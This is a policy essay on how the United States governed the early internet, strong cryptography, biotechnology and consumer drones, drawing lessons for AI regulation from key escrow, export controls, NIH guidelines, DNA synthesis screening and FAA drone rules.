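Supporters of light regulation can point to the internet's growth and to the speed of private repair. University experts dealt with the Morris worm in two days without waiting for orders. Kesan and Shah criticise the privatisation but agree that companies' self-interest kept the network fast and reliable. A review of Shane Greenstein's history of the commercial internet in Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes how competing providers replaced a single government contractor and worked out their own terms for exchanging traffic.

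Officials might also have chosen the wrong protections. The World Wide Web did not overtake file transfer in packets carried on NSFNET until April 1995, the backbone's last month. Security rules written in 1993 would have suited a network used mainly for email and moving files. The Pentagon's experience with grading computers had already shown how badly a detailed security standard could age. Strict controls deep inside the network could also have slowed it or made new uses harder to add. And the worst known accident had mostly wasted people's time. Vermeer applies similar reasoning to AI and thinks internet-style governance may suit systems that pose minimal risks.

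The number of connected networks rose from 217 to more than 50,000 while the NSF paid for the backbone and a single team ran it, which weakens the growth argument. Public sponsorship evidently did not prevent growth, and a few security conditions at the exchange points might not have either.

Private repair also worked better in a small community of researchers who knew one another. A regional network director told Kesan and Shah that routing faults on the privatised internet could be hard to fix because companies blamed each other and nobody had authority over them all. In February 2000 attackers used many hijacked computers to flood websites with traffic. The next month the director of the institute that housed CERT told a Senate subcommittee that new versions of software still had the same kinds of flaws as the old. Much of the harm fell on people who made none of these decisions, such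 as website owners whose pages went offline and email users who received spam because the system did not verify senders.

Telephone companies had handled a similar problem differently. In the 1960s, hobbyists learned to make free calls by imitating the tones that controlled the network. The companies were losing money to this fraud, and in the 1980s they redesigned their signalling system, which removed many of the weaknesses. An internet provider, by contrast, could often leave others to bear the losses from an attack.

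Congress can regulate private networks at any time, so Kesan and Shah overstate the case when they call the redesign of the early 1990s the government's one chance to build in protections such as secure email. But in 1993 the NSF could have attached security conditions to exchange points it was already paying for. After 1995 the government would have needed a regulator willing to impose those conditions on companies.

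## Strong cryptography: a state monopoly lost to academics and firms

Encryption turns a message into code that only someone with the right key can read. Strong encryption could have protected much of the traffic on the early commercial internet, but the US government restricted its export until 2000, and companies often sold the weak export version to Americans too. The NSA and the FBI had strong powers and good reasons to stop their targets from using encryption to hide messages, but no agency had similar powers to protect people whose messages were too easy for others to read.

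### How the government lost its monopoly

Until the 1970s only governments could afford serious work on codes, according to the NSA's declassified history of the Cold War. A 1948 paper by Claude Shannon of Bell Labs had made cryptography an academic subject, but civilian demand for it was low until banks began to rely on computers. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM to secure its cash machines.

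Senders and receivers at the time used the same secret key and had to exchange it safely beforehand. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this prior exchange. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a practical system, now called RSA. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and a private key that decodes it.

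Suppose Anna multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. She publishes 33 and a second number, 3, as her public key. To send her the number 4, Ben raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the coded message. Anna raises 31 to the power of her private key, 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. She could work out the 7 because she knew the two primes: (3 – 1) × (11 – 1) is 20, and 3 × 7 is one more than 20. An eavesdropper can easily split 33 into 3 and 11, but no ordinary computer can do the same in a practical amount of time when each prime has 300 digits.

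The government helped pay for the research that ended its monopoly. Hellman had a grant from the National Science Foundation, which funded RSA jointly with the Office of Naval Research. The NSA had seen Rivest's grant application but missed the danger because its wording was so general. Government cryptographers had discovered the same technique about five years earlier and kept it secret.

The NSA then looked for ways to keep such work out of print. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that papers for a coming conference might need approval under arms-export rules. Senate investigators concluded that he had acted on his own. Admiral Inman, the agency's new director, had his lawyers draft a bill letting a board restrict sensitive research for up to five years, but Congress never seriously considered it. He had more success persuading academics to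 accept a voluntary review of papers before publication, and the reviewers asked for very few changes. Vermeer attributes the government's early success in controlling encryption to this kind of agreement, which broke down as commercial uses grew.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked companies for a code to protect federal agencies' unclassified data. IBM offered one developed from its work for banks. The NSA agreed to help evaluate it, though its staff disagreed about whether it should. A good public code could spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently learned that Soviet spies were collecting information from the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies.

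The NSA helped IBM strengthen the code against every attack except trying all the keys. It also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys. At a workshop in 1976, Bureau officials said their existing computers would need 17,000 years to try every 56-bit key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a special $72 million machine could do it in a day. Both estimates come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). The other rows below scale them to different key lengths.

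| Key length | Possible keys | Bureau's existing computers | Proposed $72 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 4.4 million years | 256 days |
| 56 bits | 72 million billion | 17,000 years | 1 day |
| 48 bits | 280,000 billion | 66 years | 6 minutes |

The committee's staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. IBM agreed that 56 bits was more than enough for business. The NSA's own history, however, describes officials looking for a code strong enough for the public but still vulnerable to a very expensive attack.

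Critics also suspected a hidden weakness in the code, but they were probably wrong. In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a powerful new method of attack, and the designers had already protected the standard against it. The short key was the real problem. Most scientists the committee consulted expected the standard to be safe for at least five to ten years, but it stayed in use for much longer. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The NSA was only partly to blame for the delay, since it had proposed a replacement in 1987 and banks had asked to keep the old code because they had invested so much in it.

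### Two dangers with unequal owners

In November 1977, President Carter tried to divide responsibility for cryptography. The NSA would keep protecting defence information, while the Commerce Department would protect other sensitive information and deal with private companies. The NSA resisted for the rest of his term, and he left office before his science adviser could settle the dispute. The Computer Security Act of 1987 favoured the Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards, but only for unclassified federal systems.

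The NSA and the FBI were responsible for the risk that criminals and foreign governments would hide their communications, and both had real powers to deal with it. The NSA advised the State Department on export licences and had a large budget for breaking codes, and the FBI could obtain wiretap orders. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, was responsible for the risk that the communications of citizens and firms would be exposed. It could recommend a code to a bank, but it could not order the bank to use it or stop the NSA from arguing for a weaker one.

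In Leung's life cycle of cryptography, the main contest began in 1991. By then companies were putting encryption into ordinary products, and the FBI was asking for a ban on any encryption it could not decode in real time. In a classified 1992 report, the bureau warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities, unfettered by legal process".

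### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) writes that the government feared criminals would use it, and that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T recalled its original model and switched to the government's chip, called Clipper. In return, the government agreed to buy many of the new devices. The White House announced the plan in April 1993.

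Clipper used a secret NSA code with an 80-bit key, about 17 million times as many keys as the 1977 standard. It also gave the government a way in, known as key escrow:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one part of that key.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key for that conversation.
3. Each device sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, the temporary key (locked with the chip's permanent key) and a 16-bit checksum for detecting false blocks. The other device would not decode anything until it had received a block that passed the check.
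4. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call and the block, read the serial number, and asked the two agencies for their parts of the permanent key.
5. They combined the parts, unlocked the temporary key and decoded the call.

Neither agency could listen alone, because someone with only one part of the permanent key knew nothing about the full key. The full key had a 1 wherever the two parts differed, so if one part was 0110 and the other 1100, for example, the key was 1010.

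The government had no law requiring people to use Clipper, so it tried to create a market for it. It made the system a federal standard in February 1994, despite receiving about 300 public comments against and two in favour. Officials hoped that government purchases would lower the price and encourage other buyers, as they had with early computer chips. The FBI bought about 9,000 of AT&T's devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each, but this was a tiny share of the telephone market.

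Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tested a related device that the NSA had lent him. He wanted to know what stopped a user from keeping the strong encryption while disabling the government's access. The only real obstacle was the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A computer could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, usually after tens of thousands of attempts. The other device would accept the false block, but the police could not get a usable key from it. Blaze sent his paper to the NSA, whose staff took it well, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page in 1994.

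By July 1994 the administration was already backing away from Clipper in favour of key escrow in software, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). Only AT&T ever produced a full product with the system. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum. Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, and the store of keys would have been an attractive target for spies. Criminals could have bought another product, and foreign customers had even less reason to want a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt.

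### Export controls

The government's other tool, export control, was older and stronger. American law classed encryption as a munition, so companies could sell products of any strength at home but needed a State Department licence to export them. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a firm that made a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners had to maintain two products, and many firms therefore made only the weak one, which they sold to Americans too.

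| Date | What firms could export | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Ordinary software with keys of up to 40 bits | State |
| October 1996 offer | 56-bit keys, if the firm promised to build in a way to recover them | Commerce, from November |
| September 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise | Commerce |
| January 2000 | Mass-market products with keys of any length, after one review | Commerce |

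A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. In 1993 a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products, at least 48 of which used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* sold over 1,500 copies abroad, but when the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a disk containing the same code, the State Department classed the disk as a defence article.

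Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, noticed that the government allowed exports of hash functions, which produce a short fingerprint of a file, but not of encryption. He wrote a small program that turned a hash function into an encryption system, and spent years asking for permission to publish it. In February 1995 the Electronic Frontier Foundation announced that it would sponsor his lawsuit. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that computer source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they made people get permission before publishing.

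In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Commerce wanted American firms to sell more abroad, but the order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a say in export decisions. Patel found the Commerce rules unconstitutional as well. An appeals panel agreed with her in May 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court settled the question.

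Firms also had to show progress on key recovery every six months or risk losing the 56-bit concession. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to develop it, but some were evidently not fully committed. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold RSA encryption and belonged to the alliance, attacked the government's plan in the *New York Times* in 1997.

### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups about the end of key escrow. Most gave the greatest weight to companies' warning that foreigners would not buy products the US government could decode. Microsoft led much of the lobbying. The companies' warning became much more believable in 1997, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow and the European Commission openly rejected it.

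A 1996 National Research Council study, ordered by Congress, also helped them by recommending that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that export controls gradually loosen. Privacy groups had opposed Clipper from the start, but Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, doubted they could have won without Silicon Valley. He also thought nobody had examined the companies' claims closely. For example, foreign governments could have held the keys for products sold in their own countries.

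Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed with the majority and called the court rulings the main cause. Bruce McConnell, who helped run the White House's encryption group, recalled that papers for the President never mentioned the cases as important to the policy. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and all 11 interviewees had reputations or causes to defend. The interviews also mostly concern the end of key escrow in 1997. The courts could have mattered more to the export decision of 2000, which came after the appeals panel's ruling.

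The FBI's forecast looked too pessimistic for about fifteen years. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps that courts approved in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that they could usually find the unencrypted message, or its key, on someone's computer. The forecast looks more accurate now that phones and popular messaging apps use strong encryption by default. By the end of the 2010s, annual reports recorded hundreds of encrypted wiretaps, few of which investigators could decode.

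Weak encryption also did lasting damage. Vermeer points out that the export rules led engineers to include weak "export-grade" options in technical standards, and that these remained long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old weak keys. In 2023 other researchers found a related problem in radios that police and emergency services use in many countries.

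### Later fights over access

In 2013 the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency had kept looking for ways into commercial encryption, sometimes by secretly influencing product designs. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument.

The leaks made it more important for American firms to show foreign customers that they were independent. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock the iPhone of a gunman from a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused because the software it would have to write could unlock other phones too. The FBI dropped the case after a third party found another way in, so the courts did not decide whether the government could force a company to weaken its own product.

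In 2024 officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, including systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of key escrow had described this kind of danger in the 1990s. That December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messages, which the service carrying them cannot read. The agency could give the public the same advice, but it could not require phone companies or app makers to offer this encryption.

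### Can people trust codes from the government?

NIST still depended on the NSA's expertise, and this eventually hurt NIST's reputation. In 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for keys that the NSA had written. The next year, researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain values in the method could know a secret that let them predict its output, and therefore the keys. The Snowden documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had deliberately built in the weakness. NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

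The discovery also cast doubt on a set of elliptic curves that NIST had adopted in 2000 with the NSA's help. Computers use these mathematical objects to create digital signatures that now secure much of the web. The NSA had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve without explaining where it came from. A standard calculation scrambled the seed to produce part of the curve's formula, which prevented anyone from choosing a convenient curve directly. But an agency that secretly knew how to break some rare kind of curve could have tried different seeds until one produced a curve of that kind. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable given what the NSA had done with the random numbers.

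The AI company Anthropic solved the puzzle in October 2026 with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traces the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. According to the paper, the best earlier story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke phrase about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program.

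This leaves very little room for a trick. In 2017 Bernstein, by then a well-known cryptographer, and his colleague Tanja Lange described how the NSA might have searched about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds to find a weak curve. Valsorda calculates that the clock method allowed only about 2<sup>30</sup> (a billion) choices, even if the agency could pick any moment in those two years. If one curve in 2<sup>70</sup> were weak, a billion attempts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. The NSA apparently also skipped about half of the valid seeds, for reasons nobody has explained, but Valsorda's calculation allows for that.

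Most specialists already trusted the curves, because more than 25 years of public research had found no weakness in them. Even so, a short note from the NSA in 2000 could have prevented a long argument. Meanwhile, Bernstein had designed a rival curve, which many products adopted.

NIST will eventually retire these curves because a large quantum computer could break them and RSA. It chose their successors through a public competition, as it did when it replaced the Data Encryption Standard in 2001, and published the first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. This process lets outsiders attack the candidates before NIST approves them. HAWK, a candidate for a further signature standard, had survived two years of expert review when a Claude model found a much better attack on it, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. No working system was using HAWK.

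NIST therefore has a clearer claim to own the risk of exposure than it did in the 1970s, but private companies still decide when to replace their old encryption, unless a customer or regulator requires it.

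## Biotechnology: rules that followed the grant money and then the product

Federal grants paid for early research in public-key cryptography and genetic engineering. The agencies that funded RSA attached no safety rules to it, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, set safety rules for biologists. Those rules applied only where NIH money went. When companies began to sell genetically engineered products, three other agencies regulated the products under existing laws on drugs, food, plant pests and pesticides.

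### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used enzymes to cut DNA from different sources, joined the pieces, and put the result into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Scientists call such a combination recombinant DNA.

Paul Berg, another Stanford biologist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest work. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger and to hold off on some experiments.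 The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the rules that followed dealt with accidents.

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff worked carefully, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH banned six kinds of experiment, including cloning genes for powerful toxins, releasing engineered organisms outdoors, and growing more than 10 litres of some cultures.

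No law had told the NIH to protect the public from recombinant DNA, so its power came from its grants. It could require the universities it funded to set up safety committees and report on their work, and it could withdraw funding. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grant funding in 1981 after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. But the NIH could not require a company that took none of its money to follow its guidelines or report to it. The NIH was also promoting the research it oversaw, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with nuclear power.

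### Why Congress left private laboratories out

A committee of federal agencies concluded in March 1977 that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research, and recommended a new one. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already passed an ordinance that applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission and would have let cities and states set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave regulation to the health department and to limit local rules.

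Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard, especially against a patchwork of local laws. They also had new evidence. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become capable of causing an epidemic. Cohen reported that bacteria could make similar DNA combinations without human help. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September, and a narrower House bill died in 1978 without a floor vote. Fear of an accident had brought the issue to Congress, but that fear faded before the two chambers agreed on who should be in charge of regulation.

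Companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary procedure that let them register projects without giving up trade secrets. They had good reasons to cooperate, since an accident could have revived the bills and the scientists they hired were used to the rules. But the NIH could not punish a firm that chose not to take part.

### Genentech and the patent ruling

Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with the new method. Its race to produce human insulin shows how rules written for early experiments could affect competitors differently. A Harvard team wanted to use a natural copy of the human gene, which required P4 containment under the guidelines, so in 1978 the team had to travel to a British military laboratory. The experiment failed there because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech and its partners built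 the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and their bacteria produced human insulin in August 1978.

In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Ananda Chakrabarty, an engineer at General Electric, could patent a bacterium he had altered to break down oil. Opponents had warned of the dangers of genetic research, but the majority replied that Congress and the executive branch should weigh them. Companies could now own living inventions, although Congress had just failed to decide who would oversee the laboratories that made them. Leung dates the start of biotechnology's commercial phase to 1980.

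Genentech's insulin itself fell under existing rules. Any new drug needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), no matter who made it or how, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982.

### Three agencies and one framework

It was harder to decide which rules covered outdoor releases. In 1983 the NIH approved a plan by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to spray potatoes with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. Campaigners sued, and a judge stopped the test in 1984 because the NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. His order did not apply to private companies. One of them, Advanced Genetic Sciences, was developing similar bacteria, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began regulating as pesticides. The EPA later fined the firm for injecting the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission.

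The Reagan White House wanted to settle such questions without a new law. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, was based on the principle that agencies should judge a product by what it is and how people will use it, regardless of how it was made, so existing laws would be enough. The FDA regulated food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture regulated possible plant pests, and the EPA regulated pesticides and certain industrial microbes. The NIH kept its guidelines for funded laboratory work.

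All three agencies finished reviewing Monsanto's MON 810 corn in 1996. The corn carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills caterpillars feeding on the plant.

| Agency | Why it had a say | What it examined | Its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | The corn contained DNA from a plant virus | Whether the corn could harm other plants | Could restrict planting and transport |
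| EPA | The protein kills insects | Effects on people, wildlife and insect resistance | Could refuse approval or set conditions |
| FDA | People and animals eat corn | Nutrients, toxins and possible allergies | Could act against unsafe food, but the review was voluntary |

The EPA's conditions also applied to farmers. To slow the spread of resistant insects, the agency eventually required most growers in the main corn-producing states to plant at least 20% of their corn without the insect-killing gene. The FDA's role was much weaker. Monsanto told the FDA that it had found the corn safe, and the FDA replied that it had no further questions.

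The division of labour failed with another insect-resistant corn, StarLink. In 1998 the EPA approved it only for animal feed, because the agency could not rule out that the corn's insecticidal protein caused allergies. Farmers and grain dealers did not keep StarLink separate from other corn, and in 2000 campaigners found traces of it in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them.

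Yinong Yang, a plant scientist at Pennsylvania State University, developed a mushroom that needed no federal review. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete a few letters of DNA from a white button mushroom so that it would brown more slowly. He added no DNA from a plant pest, and in April 2016 the Department of Agriculture told him it would not regulate the mushroom. The EPA had no role because the mushroom made no pesticide, and consulting the FDA was optional.

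The danger was probably small, since breeders have long sold crops with random mutations that nobody reviews. But under the framework's principle, the method used to make a product should not determine whether it is reviewed, yet a developer who used plant-virus DNA to make an equally harmless mushroom would have faced a review. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture rewrote its rules and exempted many simple edits, but a federal court threw out the new rules in December 2024.

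### Dangerous pathogens and risky experiments

The Coordinated Framework was meant for products that firms wanted to sell, and did little to stop someone who wanted to spread a disease. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a private collection. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of the most dangerous pathogens. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. The next year Congress required anyone who held a listed pathogen to register with the government and pass security checks. The FBI later blamed the letters on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory.

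These rules apply to both private and public laboratories. They came after frightening events, as the disaster explanation would predict. Their main weakness is that they cover only what is on a list, so a scientist may be able to make an unlisted germ more dangerous without falling under them.

In 2011 two research teams with NIH grants announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Research that gives a germ new or stronger abilities is called gain-of-function research. It can help scientists recognise threats in nature, but an escaped virus could start an epidemic. The US government issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and from 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding some of the work. Each policy relied mainly on conditions attached to federal money.

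In 2022, Boston University researchers combined the outer protein of the omicron coronavirus with an earlier strain. NIH officials said they should have heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and had no duty to tell them. Its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiment.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

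Scientists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes it and mails it to them. A chemically made poliovirus showed in 2002 that this could be dangerous. Private companies took the first steps against misuse and developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The US health department followed with guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

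To screen a DNA order, the supplier checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with known DNA. Under the 2024 federal framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains it, the software examined every overlapping stretch of 200 letters. The order needed a closer look if any stretch matched a regulated pathogen or toxin better than anything else, unless an unregulated organism had exactly the same sequence. The exception matters because many genes do the same ordinary jobs in harmless and harmful microbes. Checking shorter stretches makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence but produces more false alarms.

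Voluntary screening was unreliable. In an FBI-approved test, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal life-science grants, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Grant holders could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers that did not sell to them had no duty to screen.

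### The 2025 order and what followed

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order on biological research. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and required officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. It also required a strategy to cover research without federal funding, including a proposal for new legislation if existing powers fell short.

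The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bans federal money for experiments that could seriously harm society and are likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or evade a vaccine. An independent review body must examine borderline proposals. Scientists who find that their work has crossed the line must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities with federal grants must also report dangerous experiments that other sponsors pay for. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new law.

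The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy defines the banned categories broadly and says that shutting down such work will hurt the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and training. The policy does allow work on essential medical products, so its effect will depend largely on how reviewers interpret the definitions.

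The new screening policy followed on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Grant holders will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must:

1. verify their customers;
2. screen orders of 50 letters or more with software that the standards agency NIST has tested;
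3. report suspicious orders;
4. keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. NIST will now test suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework.

Drawing on coverage in the journal *Science*, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Esvelt welcomed the policy but warned that someone could still order many shorter pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover the machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the job.

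A company that takes no federal money will therefore face fewer rules than a grant holder for some of the same work:

| Activity | Laboratory with a federal grant | Company with no federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal money, and a duty to report work that others fund | No general ban, only encouragement to adopt oversight |
| Buying synthetic DNA from October 2027 | Certified suppliers only | Any supplier |
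| Keeping a listed pathogen, such as Ebola virus | Registration and security checks | The same |
| Selling an insect-resistant crop | Reviews under the Coordinated Framework | The same |

Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond grant holders. The House bill, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the legislation would have to be reintroduced.

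### A fair use of old law, or a technology without an owner

The grant and product rules had good points. They let agencies act in 1976 and 1986 without waiting for Congress, which had tried and failed to pass a law in 1977 and 1978. The FDA already knew how to judge drugs and the EPA how to judge pesticides, and a new biotechnology agency would have had to hire experts from them. The NIH could also relax its guidelines as evidence accumulated, which is harder to do with a statute. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in more than fifty years, though people still dispute whether covid-19 came from a laboratory. Vermeer thinks a similar model might suit AI that is easy to obtain but may pose great risks.

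Critics say that nobody oversees biotechnology as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of biological threat. An experiment can be dangerous whoever pays for it and whether or not it leads to a product. Business now pays for most American research and development. One federal grant can still bring a whole university under the rules, but a company can avoid the grant conditions by funding its own research. Congress created a compensation scheme for nuclear reactor accidents but has never created one for laboratory accidents.

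The defence is strongest for drugs and crops, which have to pass through a market where a regulator can stop them. It is weak for pathogen research and DNA orders, where the harm could come before anyone tries to sell anything. Many DNA suppliers agree, and in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) names industry support as one source of the political momentum for screening laws, though she also warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules. Private launch firms asked for a regulator in the 1980s to escape a complicated set of approvals, whereas responsible DNA suppliers support screening laws because screening costs money and they compete with firms that skip it.

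## Consumer drones: one agency for flight safety, several for attack

Small drones are aircraft, so the aviation regulator, the FAA, became responsible for them, just as agencies that already regulated food and pesticides became responsible for genetically engineered crops. The FAA could write rules to prevent collisions, but it could not physically stop a pilot who meant to hurt people. Until 2018, the only civilian agency with clear legal power to do so was the Energy Department, and only at its own sites.

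### From gunnery targets to shop shelves

The armed services flew radio-controlled aircraft as gunnery targets in the 1930s and were firing missiles from Predator drones by 2001. The cheap quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, came instead from consumer electronics. It needed light batteries, cameras and motion sensors, which the smartphone industry was making cheaply by 2010. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which came ready to fly and cost less than $700. Public money also played a part, because these drones find their position with GPS, which the Pentagon built and runs.

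DJI is commonly estimated to have at least 70% of the world market for consumer drones, and by some estimates it has about 90% of the American market. By 2025 Americans had registered more than 800,000 drones with the FAA, roughly half of them for commercial use. Americans own more drones than that, because one registration covers all of a hobbyist's drones and the lightest hobby models don't have to be registered.

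Consumer drones also became a military danger. By 2017, Islamic State fighters in Iraq were dropping grenades on troops from quadcopters that anyone could buy. At home, smugglers used drones to deliver drugs and phones to prisons.

### Why the FAA owned collisions

The FAA's power over small drones depended on whether they legally counted as aircraft. The agency fined Raphael Pirker $10,000 for recklessly flying a foam model plane over the University of Virginia in 2011, and he argued that the model was not an aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, ruled in 2014 that it was.

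Since 2016 commercial drone pilots have had to pass a test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and position. These rules work on people who want to obey them or fear a fine. In January 2025 a man flew a DJI drone into a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. Investigators traced him and he pleaded guilty. The case may deter other careless pilots, but it would not deter an attacker who expects to be caught.

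The FAA was also no longer responsible for preventing attacks. After the hijackings of September 2001, Congress moved aviation security to the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which later became part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The TSA concentrated on airports and passengers, not on small aircraft over football grounds.

### The law that protected drones

The FAA could fine drone pilots because federal law defines an aircraft as any "contrivance" used or designed to fly. The same definition protected their drones, because damaging or disabling an aircraft is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A police officer who shot down a two-pound quadcopter could therefore break a law written with airliners in mind.

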